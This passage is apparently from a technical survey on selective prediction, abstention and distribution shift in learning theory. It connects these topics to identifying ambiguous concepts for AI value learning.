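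They name two main obstacles. The first is that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear hypotheses. They leave open what guarantees are possible for richer classes such as neural networks. For exact classification, the threshold example shows that a faster algorithm would not be enough, because any learner that is certain to make no mistakes must abstain on every contested input, and an opponent can supply these endlessly.

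The second obstacle is that the guarantee depends on realizability. István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári relaxed this condition in 2011 for numerical predictions. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) explains that they assume some hypothesis in H lies within a distance Δ of the truth and that the learner knows Δ in advance. But Taylor and colleagues point out that even for linear hypotheses, the number of labels may then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

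Later work has mostly relaxed the ban on mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which a mistake has an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one, and describes a version that allows a fixed number k of mistakes. Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Suppose H has N hypotheses, and the learner abstains only when each label is predicted by at least √N of the remaining hypotheses. Each abstention then eliminates at least √N hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most √N times under this rule. Otherwise it predicts the majority label. If that is wrong, fewer than √N hypotheses remain, and the learner can follow the strict KWIK rule from then on. It abstains at most about 2√N times in total. For a million hypotheses, that is 2,000 abstentions instead of 999,999.

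This saving does not help with infinite classes, for which 2√N is also infinite. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) handles these classes by extending the Littlestone dimension, which is the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee if it cannot abstain. The extended dimension bounds the number of abstentions for a given number of permitted mistakes.

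Permitting mistakes also changes which labels the learner needs. A strict KWIK learner gains nothing from the label of an input it has answered, since it already knows that label, but a learner that may be wrong needs those labels to find its mistakes. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* notes that the relaxed KWIK model therefore requires a label for every input, whether or not the learner abstains.

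Other researchers have studied sequences in which most inputs are random but an opponent inserts some of its own, with correct labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) places this work in the same line of research as KWIK and the "reliable learning" that Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed in 1988. In this model, the learner is penalized for mistakes on all inputs but for abstentions only on the random ones, because abstaining on an inserted input is reasonable.

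In 2024, Surbhi Goel and colleagues gave two algorithms that work without knowing the distribution of the random inputs, one for classes of VC dimension 1 and one for rectangles. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) derives both from a common principle. The learner assigns the version space a score and predicts a label only if a wrong prediction would lower the score by at least a fixed amount. Because the score can fall only so far, the number of mistakes is limited. If the score meets a few further conditions, the combined share of mistakes and counted abstentions among all inputs approaches zero as the sequence grows.

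## What happens when deployment inputs come from a different distribution?

In the realizable case, a learner that answers only uncontested inputs makes no errors under any deployment distribution Q. But it abstains on a share Q(DIS(V)) of deployment inputs, and the disagreement coefficient θ under the training distribution P helps to limit only P(DIS(V)). For the tank photographs, P(DIS(V)) is 0, but Q(DIS(V)) can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how often Q produces mismatched photographs.

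Most of the results below assume covariate shift, in which the input distribution changes but each input's correct label stays the same.

### A bounded ratio between the distributions

Suppose no set of inputs is more than C times as likely under Q as under P. This applies to the region of disagreement too, so

Q(DIS(V)) ≤ C × P(DIS(V)).

For thresholds, 10,000 random labels limit P(DIS(V)) to about 0.24% with 99% confidence. If C = 5, at most about 1.2% of deployment inputs are contested. The limit under P is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so lowering the limit under Q to 0.24% takes about five times as many labels.

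When two features always occur together in training but not in deployment, no finite C exists. Mismatched photographs have probability zero under P but positive probability under Q, so multiplying their probability under P by any finite C still gives zero, which is less than their probability under Q.

Even a few exceptions in the training data change this. Suppose one training photograph in 1,000 is mismatched, with both kinds of mismatch equally common, and Q produces all four patterns equally often. Each mismatched pattern then has probability 0.05% under P and 25% under Q, so C = 500. A training set of 1,000 photographs has a 61% chance of missing a given mismatched pattern, but the chance falls to 0.7% with 10,000 photographs.

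### The shifted disagreement coefficient

C can be unnecessarily pessimistic because it takes account of every set of inputs, including those on which the surviving hypotheses agree. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, instead adapt the disagreement coefficient to two distributions:

Θ(ε) = sup over r > ε of Q(DIS(B_P(h*, r))) / r.

The ball is defined by distance under P, which the training labels control, while the region of disagreement is measured by its probability under Q, the deployment distribution. If all the remaining hypotheses are within r of the target under P, for some r above ε, they disagree on at most a fraction Θ(ε) × r of the deployment inputs.

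Balcan and colleagues prove that after a number of random training examples of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, a learner that abstains on contested inputs answers on average at least

1 − Θ(ε) × ε − δ

of the inputs from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the examples bring every survivor within ε of the target under P, and the coefficient then limits the contested share under Q. The standard result for the realizable case achieves the first step with only about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, so the theorem asks for more labels than it needs.

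For the tank photographs, the ball of any radius below 1/2 contains the four functions that fit the training data. If all four patterns are equally common in deployment, these functions disagree on half of the inputs, so Θ(ε) = 1/(2ε) for small ε, although θ under P is only 2. The product Θ(ε) × ε stays at 1/2 as ε shrinks, so the theorem correctly predicts that more training labels will not reduce the abstentions.

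The coefficient can also be small when P and Q share no inputs. Balcan and colleagues consider halfspaces through the origin, with training inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 and deployment inputs over a sphere of radius 2. No finite C exists, but every such halfspace gives x and 2x the same label, so Θ equals θ under P, which is at most π√d.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose P has density 2x on the interval from 0 to 1, so small inputs are rare, while Q is uniform. The target labels every input 1. A threshold at z mislabels the inputs below z, which have probability z² under P and z under Q. The ball of radius r therefore contains the thresholds up to √r. These disagree on a fraction √r of the deployment inputs, so Θ(ε) = 1/√ε. To reduce the contested share under Q to 1%, the learner must bring the survivors within 0.01% of the target under P, which takes about 100 times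 as many labels as it would without the shift.

A shift can reduce the disagreement. Suppose the training distribution P is uniform from −1/2 to 1/2, the deployment distribution Q is uniform from −1 to 1, and the target threshold is at 0. Thresholds within r of the target then disagree on a fraction r of the deployment inputs, compared with 2r of the training inputs. Balcan and colleagues therefore give Θ = 1. This value is correct for radii below 1/2, but at r = 1/2 the ball also contains thresholds outside the training range, and the ratio of deployment disagreement to r rises to 2. One positive and one negative training example rule out those thresholds.

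Balcan and colleagues also prove upper bounds for more realistic problems. For halfspaces through the origin, Θ(ε) is at most of order √d × log(d/ε) if P and Q are both log-concave with mean zero and identity covariance. The argument is the same as without a shift, except that inputs near the target's boundary or far from the centre must be rare under Q rather than P.

Their bound for smooth boundaries requires the density of P to be at least a fixed multiple of some smooth function and the density of Q to be at most a fixed multiple of the same function. This means training data may oversample some inputs and deployment may omit others, but deployment must not concentrate on inputs that are rare in training.

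An active learner sometimes needs no such limit on density. For halfspaces through the origin, Sharma shows that a learner can take its labels from one distribution and achieve a small error on another. The first distribution must give positive probability to every open set of directions or its mirror image, and the second must give zero probability to every plane through the origin. For all such pairs, the learner uses on the order of d log³d × log(d/(εδ)) labels, but the number of unlabelled inputs depends on the distributions, and no single limit holds for all pairs.

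### The Ben-David divergence

In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and it has to answer every deployment input. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare the two distributions through pairs of hypotheses. Their divergence is based on the largest change in the distance between any two hypotheses in H:

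div(P, Q) = sup over h, h′ in H of |d_Q(h, h′) − d_P(h, h′)|.

Some papers include a factor of 2, as *Multimodal Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) does for a related divergence that uses single hypotheses instead of pairs. Without that factor, the error bound that *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) quotes is

error under Q ≤ error under P + div(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the smallest total of the two errors that any one hypothesis in H can achieve.

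To see why, let g be the hypothesis that achieves λ. The trained classifier h disagrees with g under P with probability at most the sum of their errors under P. This probability can be at most div(P, Q) higher under Q. Adding the error of g under Q gives the bound.

The divergence bounds the error of one classifier, while the mass of the region of disagreement is the share of inputs on which any classifiers consistent with the training data disagree. Either can be much larger than the other.

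Suppose the training distribution P is uniform from 0 to 1, the deployment distribution Q is uniform from 0.9 to 1, and the training labels show that the threshold lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Every threshold consistent with those labels classifies every deployment input correctly. But thresholds at 0.9 and 1 disagree on 10% of the training inputs and all of the deployment inputs, so the divergence is 90%. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that bounds of this kind are loose because the supremum is taken over both hypotheses in the pair. In this example, the training labels rule out both the threshold at 0.9 and the one at 1.

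The single-point class shows the opposite. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, the target labels them all 0, training covers 500 of them, and deployment uses the other 500. Any two hypotheses differ on at most two inputs, so the divergence is 2/500, or 0.4%. Yet every deployment input is contested, because the concept that labels only that input 1 fits all the training data.

| Problem | Divergence | Region mass under Q |
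|---|---|---|
| Tank photographs, four equally common patterns | 50% | 50% |
| Thresholds, deployment inputs far from the target threshold | 90% | 0% |
| Single points, deployment on the unlabelled half | 0.4% | 100% |
| Halfspaces through the origin, spheres of radius 1 and 2 | 0% | same as under P |

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that finite unlabelled samples from P and Q are enough to estimate the H-divergence when H has finite VC dimension. These samples are not enough to estimate λ, because it depends on the deployment labels. If λ is large, no hypothesis in H is accurate under both distributions, and the bound guarantees little even when the input distributions are similar. Under the realizable form of covariate shift, λ is zero.

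### Selective classification for arbitrary inputs

Unlabelled deployment inputs also show which parts of the region of disagreement matter in practice. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use them to decide which inputs a classifier should reject. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. In their model, called PQ learning, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ for any P and Q and any target in H:

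P(x is outside S) + Q(x is in S and h(x) is wrong) ≤ ε.

The definition limits the rejection rate under P because no fixed limit under Q would be reasonable. For example, if all four tank patterns are equally common in deployment, a careful learner should reject half of the photographs. The rejection rate under Q can exceed the rate under P by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set. For the photographs, this distance is 1/2.

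Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier c in H that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a fraction e of the deployment inputs, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

If the learner chooses brightness as h from the training photographs, tank type is a possible c. The two disagree on half of the deployment photographs, so Rejectron rejects all of those.

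The target agrees with h on the training inputs, so when Rejectron stops, the target can disagree with h on at most a fraction e of the deployment sample still in S. This limits h's errors.

Every round rejects more than a fraction e of the deployment sample, so there are at most 1/e rounds. No round rejects any of the n training inputs, so the probability under P of the inputs rejected in each round is probably at most of order d/n. Over all rounds, the probability of rejection under P is then at most of order d/(en). The sum of the two limits, e + d/(en), is smallest when e = √(d/n).

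Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and show that no learner can do much better for arbitrary P and Q. With d = 4 and n = 10,000, √(d/n) is 2%. Without a shift, the corresponding rate is d/n, or 0.04%.

Because c and h both fit all the training labels, everything Rejectron rejects lies in the region of disagreement, but it does not reject the whole region. In the single-point class with 600 of 1,000 inputs labelled 0, the strict rule of answering only where all survivors agree rejects the other 400. If P and Q are both uniform over the 1,000 inputs and h labels everything 0, each rival differs from h on about 0.1% of deployment inputs, so with e = 1% Rejectron rejects nothing. It answers more inputs than the strict rule but, unlike that rule, does not guarantee that every answer is correct.

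The learner must see the deployment sample before it chooses S. Otherwise, an opponent could find one misclassified input in S and repeat it indefinitely. With the sample, the learner can detect the repeated input because some c disagrees with h on a large share of the deployment inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove guarantees against an opponent who chooses the whole batch after seeing h, provided the learner sees the unlabelled batch before choosing S.

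A second algorithm, URejectron, does not use the training labels. It looks for two classifiers in H that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many deployment inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. It can therefore reject inputs whose labels the training data already determine. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, their labels place the threshold near 0.5, and many deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2. Thresholds at 1 and 2 agree on almost all the training inputs, so URejectron rejects the inputs between 1 and 2. Rejectron does not reject them, because neither threshold fits the training labels.

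Goldwasser and colleagues tested the simplest version of URejectron on handwritten letters. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on lower-case letters and put many copies of the letters it misclassified in the test set. In another, they mixed capital letters into the test set. The classifier was highly accurate on the letters it labeled, and most of the letters it rejected were those copies or capitals.

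The main guarantees require the target to be in H and to stay the same in deployment. In the agnostic version, some hypothesis has error at most η under both the training and deployment distributions, and the learner is given η. No learner can then guarantee that errors and rejections total less than order √η, where √η is 10% if η is 1%.

### Testable learning with distribution shift

A learner can also accept or reject the deployment distribution as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, propose this approach, which they call TDS learning, partly because every known way to calculate the Ben-David divergence takes exponential time, even for halfspaces. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects Q or accepts it and returns a classifier. In the realizable case, it must meet two conditions,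 each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error under Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if Q is the same as P, it accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that avoids mistakes by always rejecting. Soundness applies to every Q, but the learner may reject a Q on which its classifier would have done well.

One of their algorithms uses the region of disagreement directly. It trains a classifier to within a small distance ε′ of the target under P, then considers all the hypotheses within ε′ of that classifier. The target is one of these hypotheses, so the classifier's errors all lie in their region of disagreement. The algorithm accepts only if a small enough fraction of the unlabelled deployment inputs falls in this region.

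The coefficient θ under P determines how small ε′ must be. The algorithm requires ε′ × θ(ε′) ≤ ε/2, where θ is the largest value over all targets, so that the region has mass at most ε/2 under P. The test then accepts when Q equals P, apart from sampling error. For thresholds, with θ = 2 and ε = 1%, ε′ = 0.25% is small enough. Choosing ε′ this way prevents false alarms, and counting the deployment inputs in the region detects a harmful shift. For example, if half of the deployment photographs are mismatched, the shift shows up in the count but not in θ under P.

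The method can work even if θ grows as ε′ shrinks. If θ(ε′) grows like 1/√ε′, the region's mass still falls like √ε′, so some ε′ is small enough. With ε = 2%, ε′ would have to be 0.01%, ignoring constants.

It fails when θ is too close to 1/ε′. Klivans and colleagues give the example of a halfspace whose boundary is √d from the origin, with training inputs from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Nearly all the inputs then have the same label, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the direction of the boundary. Any two halfspaces with boundaries at this distance disagree on at most about 2e^(−d/2) of the inputs, but every input farther than √d from the origin, which is about half of them, is one on which some pair of these halfspaces disagrees. With d = 100, the learner would have to bring ε′ below about 4 × 10⁻²².

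For halfspaces this far from the origin, the algorithm returns a classifier that always gives the common label, and checks that Q rarely produces inputs far out in any direction. The check compares moments, which are averages of products of the coordinates, such as the average of x₁²x₃. If the low-degree moments of the deployment sample match those of the Gaussian, too few inputs can lie beyond the boundary to cause many errors. If the training labels are more balanced, the algorithm can locate the boundary accurately and use the region of disagreement. The combined method takes time d^(O(log 1/ε)) rather than time exponential in d.

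Moment matching alone also works for decision trees and intersections of halfspaces when the training inputs are uniform on binary vectors, and for intersections when the inputs are Gaussian. The target must lie between two low-degree polynomials whose squared difference is small on average under P. This squared difference is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the two polynomials are also close under Q, and a polynomial that fits the training labels well is accurate under Q too.

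Certifying a classifier for a new distribution can take much longer than training it. For convex sets in d dimensions with Gaussian training inputs, ordinary learning takes time roughly 2^√d, but Klivans and colleagues show that every learner for testable learning with distribution shift (TDS) needs time exponential in d. If no hypothesis is exactly right under both distributions, a TDS learner's error guarantee must also include a multiple of λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that any single hypothesis can achieve.

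Klivans and colleagues showed that any PQ learner, which rejects individual inputs, can serve as a TDS learner, which rejects whole distributions. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) later proved the converse for learners that must work for every P. The proof repeatedly uses the TDS learner as a weak test to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, then combines the results to decide whether to reject each input. Earlier evidence that PQ learning is computationally intractable for halfspaces therefore also applies to TDS learning. Efficient algorithms need assumptions about P but not about Q.

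*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) weakens the condition on the polynomials for a broad family of training distributions, requiring only the average difference between them to be small instead of the average squared difference. The result covers PQ learning and tolerant TDS learning, in which the learner must accept small shifts as well as no shift.

It is less clear what error a TDS learner can achieve efficiently when labels are noisy. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that existing lower bounds for agnostic learning cover only algorithms whose error is within ε of the best hypothesis's, so they do not immediately apply to the looser guarantees of TDS learning. The paper proposes a stricter benchmark to connect the two problems.

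*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends selective prediction to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying demonstrations. In this setting, the shift comes from a change in how the environment responds to actions, and the system can stop acting instead of declining to predict a label.

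## When does disagreement mean that the concept is ambiguous?

A concept is ambiguous when the training data fit two or more concepts that differ substantially on inputs that will matter. If the concepts that fit the labels disagree on 20% of deployment inputs, the cause may be that people could have meant either of two very different concepts, such as tank type and brightness. The same disagreement can also arise when the learner has learned the right concept but many small exceptions to it still fit the labels, which does not make the concept ambiguous.

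### Region mass and diameter

Suppose a version space contains just two hypotheses, which differ on 20% of deployment inputs. One label on any contested input decides between them.

Suppose a version space contains a common rule and 200 rivals, each of which disagrees with the rule on a different 0.1% of deployment inputs. The region of disagreement again covers 200 × 0.1% = 20% of deployment inputs. But each label that agrees with the common rule eliminates only one rival, so confirming the rule takes 200 labels. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* treats such a set of rivals as the worst case, because the learner has to sample every part of the region.

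The diameter separates these two cases. It is 20% for the two concepts and 0.2% for the other version space, where a rival differs from the common rule on 0.1% of inputs and from another rival on 0.2%. A learner that picks any survivor and asks nothing more will therefore be wrong on at most 20% of deployment inputs in the first case and at most 0.2% in the second.

The diameter cannot exceed the region mass, because two surviving hypotheses differ only inside the region. If it is much smaller, the disagreement coefficient under Q must be large. Let D be the diameter under Q, and suppose the target is in the version space. Every survivor is then within distance D of the target, so

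Q(DIS(V)) ≤ θ_Q × D, and therefore θ_Q ≥ Q(DIS(V)) / D.

θ_Q is the ordinary disagreement coefficient with Q in place of P, for any floor below D. For the common rule and its rivals, the ratio of region mass to diameter is 100, and θ_Q is 200 if the common rule is the target. A large θ_Q does not imply a large ratio, because θ_Q also depends on hypotheses that the labels have already eliminated.

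Two more version spaces with a region mass of 20% show what the ratio does not measure. One contains the thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6, with inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The other is the example from Katz-Samuels and colleagues with 100 shared inputs and 10,000 private ones, scaled down so that these inputs make up 20% of deployment inputs. The last column of the table gives the number of labels a learner needs in the worst case to bring the diameter below 0.1%, if it chooses its questions well.

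| Version space | Diameter | Region mass ÷ diameter | Average distance | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 20% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | 1 | 6.7% | 8 |
| Common rule and 200 rivals | 0.2% | 100 | 0.2% | 200 |
| Shared and private inputs | 0.2% | 100 | 0.004% | 1 |

In *Diameter-Based Active Learning*, Tosh and Dasgupta (2017) propose the average distance as an alternative to the diameter. It is the expected distance between two hypotheses drawn at random from the version space, here with equal weights.

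The thresholds have the same region mass and diameter as the two concepts, although they differ only in where they put the boundary. The learner can choose the threshold at 0.5, which is wrong on at most 10% of inputs, and each further label can halve the remaining range. There is no such intermediate choice between the two concepts. To tell these cases apart, the learner has to look at all the distances between survivors. When a concept is ambiguous, the survivors form a few groups that are far apart, whereas the thresholds are spread evenly across their range.

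*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures similar quantities for classifiers that predict whether a person will be rearrested. The "ambiguity" is the share of people for whom at least one competing classifier contradicts the baseline, and the "discrepancy" is the largest share for whom any single competitor does. On one dataset of 5,380 records, the competitors were all linear classifiers whose error was at most one percentage point above the lowest possible. The ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%.

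Each of these competing rules differs from the baseline on at most 17% of people, so any two of them differ on at most 34%. The ratio of region mass to diameter is therefore between 1.3 and 2.6, far below the ratio of 100 for the scattered exceptions. At least one competing rule would change the prediction for about one person in six.

Both measures are averages over people, so they can hide the fact that classifiers disagree more about some groups than others. On a related dataset about violent crime, competing classifiers gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

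The abstention rate does not separate the cases either. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that if a system abstains wherever a competing model gives a conflicting prediction, its abstention rate equals the ambiguity. A system that abstains on 20% of inputs could therefore have any of the four version spaces in the table.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

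Taylor and colleagues call the problem of noticing such cases inductive ambiguity identification, a name from a 2014 research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a cat detector trained only on photographs of house cats and dogs. Those photographs may not be enough to determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat, and the detector should flag that ambiguity.

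Taylor and colleagues connect this problem to active learning and write that the disagreement coefficient "resembles a notion of 'local ambiguity'".

The word "local" matters because a large θ reflects many small departures from the target. In the example with two concepts, θ_Q is 1, the lowest value it can have when there is any disagreement. With the 200 scattered exceptions, it is 200. A high coefficient is therefore a poor sign of an ambiguous concept. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), which applies the same theory to using people's preferences to learn what they want, treats a larger coefficient as a sign that learning is harder, which is closer to what θ measures.

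Taylor and colleagues also doubt that standard active learning is enough, because it usually assumes either that the hypothesis class is very simple or that the learner can sample from the deployment distribution during training. The deployment inputs may even depend on the system itself. For example, an army that learns of the tank detector may start to disguise its tanks. Two concepts that rarely differed on earlier photographs could then differ on many new ones.

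### Questions about the boundary

Detecting an ambiguous concept may be a different problem from learning a concept with few labels. Suppose the tank detector has learned to classify pictures by brightness and uses queries to find the exact cutoff. It could generate blank images of intermediate brightness and query a person on whether each one shows an American tank. The person, who doesn't know the purpose of the queries, answers no every time. The detector then classifies only very bright pictures as American tanks, and its queries still haven't included a dark picture of an American tank.

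This can happen even when tank type is in the hypothesis class. Suppose the version space contains tank type and 99 possible brightness cutoffs. A learner that tries to halve the number of hypotheses with each question starts by asking about a blank image of medium brightness. The answer "no" eliminates the lower cutoffs but not tank type, which also classifies a blank image as "no". After six such answers, only tank type and one cutoff remain, and the seventh question is the first that has to distinguish between them. With a million cutoffs, the learner asks roughly 20 questions about brightness before it has to do so.

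Eliminating as many hypotheses as possible is the wrong objective here, because it can leave the diameter of the version space unchanged. Suppose the cutoffs differ from one another on at most 10% of deployment photographs, while tank type differs from each cutoff on half of them. The diameter stays at 50% until the learner asks about tank type, however many cutoffs it eliminates.

Tosh and Dasgupta make this argument in general. They say that the learner should reduce the differences between the remaining hypotheses rather than the size of the version space. Their algorithm samples surviving hypotheses and calculates the distances between them on unlabelled inputs. For each possible question, it adds up the distances that would remain after each answer and takes the larger total. It then asks the question with the smallest such total. If the only possible questions are blank images and dark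 American tanks, this rule asks about tank type after two questions about brightness instead of six.

There is some evidence that this approach also works for neural networks. *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Chiotellis and colleagues, 2020) compared methods that reduce the diameter with methods that reduce the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses. On four image datasets, including handwritten digits and house numbers, the diameter methods shrank the version space more effectively and performed better. The experiments tested how well the networks learned the given labels, not whether the methods could find a second concept that fits them.

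A large distance between rules does not guarantee that a question is worth asking. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that has learned from examples of good and bad outcomes. It spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the people in those outcomes need brains, the programmers have lost interest. Rules about wind may disagree on many inputs, but the programmers would still regard them as absurd candidates for what people value, and the system cannot infer this from the distances.

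### When every input is contested

In a very rich class, the learner cannot rely on region mass, and the diameter may not help either. If H contains, for each input, a hypothesis that differs from the correct rule only on that input, every unlabelled input is contested, although the diameter is small. If H contains every possible function, two survivors can differ on every unlabelled input, so the diameter is as large as the region mass.

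The class of all computer programs has this problem, because a program can follow any rule and add an exception. One response is to give shorter programs more weight. Suppose there are a million inputs and each additional bit of program length halves the weight. Specifying one of a million inputs takes about 20 bits, so a program that adds one exception to a rule has about a millionth of the rule's weight. The million programs with one exception together weigh about as much as the rule, but only one of them disagrees with the rule on any given input.

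We can measure this weighted disagreement on each input by the probability that two hypotheses, drawn at random according to their weights, label it differently. If hypotheses with a share p of the total weight label the input 1, this probability is 2p(1 − p). Its average over deployment inputs equals Tosh and Dasgupta's average distance. When tank type and brightness have equal weights, the probability is 50% on each mismatched photograph. For the rule and its single exceptions, the probability is about one in a million on every input.

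But the intended concept may be the more complicated one. If tank type takes 20 bits more to describe than brightness, it has only a millionth of the weight of brightness, just like an arbitrary exception. A learner that ignored hypotheses with so little weight would also ignore tank type. Tosh and Dasgupta's guarantee reflects this difficulty, since it requires the average distance to be at most ε times the target's share of the weight for a randomly drawn hypothesis to have an expected error of at most ε. If ε is 1% and the target's share is one in a million, the average distance must be at most 10⁻⁸.

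Using weight and distance together works better. Tank type and brightness disagree on half of the photographs, while adding a single exception to a concept changes its label on only one. An arbitrary set of exceptions covering half of a million inputs would generally take about a million bits to describe. A learner that considers programs up to 100 bits longer than the simplest one that fits, and looks for those that disagree with the simplest one on many inputs, will therefore keep tank type and exclude nearly all the arbitrary alternatives. This still depends on having a language in which the intended concept is reasonably short.

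Stuart Armstrong, who researches how to extend concepts to new situations, expects that the intended goal will often rank high among the goals that fit the training data. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he considers an AI trained on videos of happy people. The simplest goal that fits this data is to produce more such videos. He argues that the goal of making actual people happy ranks below that one, but far above goals that concern stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proven.

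Armstrong also gives an example in which hundreds of hypotheses reduce to a few concepts. Each training image shows two handwritten zeros or two handwritten ones, stacked vertically. A single stroke of either digit is enough to distinguish the two kinds of image, so hundreds of rules fit the labels. But people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit.

The unlabelled images that arrive later determine which differences between rules matter. If some of them show a zero above a one, rules that use the top digit disagree with rules that use the bottom digit. Rules that use different strokes of the top digit still agree as long as each digit appears whole, and so do rules that use different strokes of the bottom digit. Within each group, the rules are at distance zero from one another under Q, so the hundreds of rules form two groups. If later images instead combine the left half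 of a zero with the right half of a one, the rules form different groups.

### When the intended concept is missing

Disagreement among hypotheses cannot reveal a concept that none of them expresses. Suppose a system considers only four possible goals: more cancer, less cancer, more years of healthy life, or fewer. A person tells it that removing a tumour is good, which rules out the goals of more cancer and fewer healthy years. The person then says that killing everyone is bad, even though it would end cancer, and this rules out the goal of less cancer. Only one goal remains, so there is no disagreement left to detect, even if people also care about something else.

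KWIK learning requires the correct hypothesis to be among those the system considers. According to MIRI's talk, it realistically won't be, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the system and the world they describe is much larger.

Classifiers can also disagree when nothing is ambiguous, because their class doesn't contain the right concept. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points, 25 for each pattern of two binary features. The label is positive when exactly one of the features is 1. No linear classifier can express this rule, and four linear classifiers tie for the lowest error, each wrong on a different pattern. Any two of the four disagree on 50 points, and no point gets the same label from all four. The data already include the right label for every pattern. More labels of the same kind would leave the four classifiers tied, so the learner needs a larger class of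 classifiers.

Taylor and colleagues discuss Bayesian classifiers, which assign probabilities to different hypotheses, as a partial remedy. If such a classifier has a variable for how much light levels matter, it can become uncertain about exactly those photographs whose classification depends on light levels. But someone has to include the right variable, which Taylor and colleagues say is difficult in practice.

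MIRI's talk proposes a weaker condition than having the correct prior, called a "grain of truth". Suppose there is a correct but unknown prior over labelling rules. The system's prior must give each rule at least 1/k of the probability that the correct prior gives it. With k = 1,000, a rule with a probability of 50% under the correct prior must receive at least 0.05%. According to the talk, early results suggested that a system could then perform well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings. A detector that can represent only brightness would still fail, because its prior gives no probability to rules based on tank type.

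A search for counterexamples, as in LARCH, can reveal a missing concept, but only if a person finds one.

### Noisy labels

Like A² and ILESS, the algorithm in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) keeps hypotheses that make slightly more mistakes than the best one, so that wrong labels don't eliminate the intended concept.

This tolerance also keeps hypotheses despite evidence against them in the labels. In a rich class, a tolerance of 1% allows hypotheses to make any exception that affects no more than 1% of training inputs, even if all the labels are correct. Every input can then fall in the region of disagreement. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance just large enough that the retained set is likely to include the classifier that will perform best in deployment. They also calculate the region for every possible tolerance, which shows whether a small change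 in tolerance would greatly change the result.

A high error rate leaves more room for disagreement. Marx and colleagues show that if the best classifier makes errors on a fraction e of the training examples, any classifier within the tolerance differs from it on at most a fraction 2e plus the tolerance. In their rearrest example, the best error was 32.7%, so the limit was about 66%. If the best error had been 1%, no classifier within the tolerance could have differed from the best one on more than 3% of the examples.

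Noise also obscures the difference between scattered and concentrated disagreement. Hanneke and Yang studied a noise condition that limits how often a label is close to a coin flip. When the noise is high, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels in the worst case, whatever their star number. A learner may therefore use many labels because their source is unreliable rather than because it has many rival hypotheses. Their method estimates how variable each input's label is, to avoid asking too many questions about inputs whose labels are nearly random.

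### Ambiguity without hypotheses

A system could also represent ambiguity by predicting answers, without listing hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues suggest a joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions, which assigns a probability to each combination of answers.

For example, suppose the system considers tank type and brightness equally likely to be the concept. It then assigns probability 1/2 to the label 1 for both a dark American tank and a bright Russian tank. Exactly one of the two labels will be 1, so learning one determines the other. By contrast, with a common rule and 200 equally likely exceptions, ruling out one exception barely changes the probabilities of the others. Strong dependence between uncertain labels therefore indicates an ambiguous concept, as do large distances between groups of hypotheses.

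Taylor and colleagues expect useful guarantees for such a system if its distribution contains a grain of truth. Computing with the full distribution would be intractable, so the system would need a good approximation. The missing-concept problem remains in another form, because the system may assign zero probability to the correct combination of answers.

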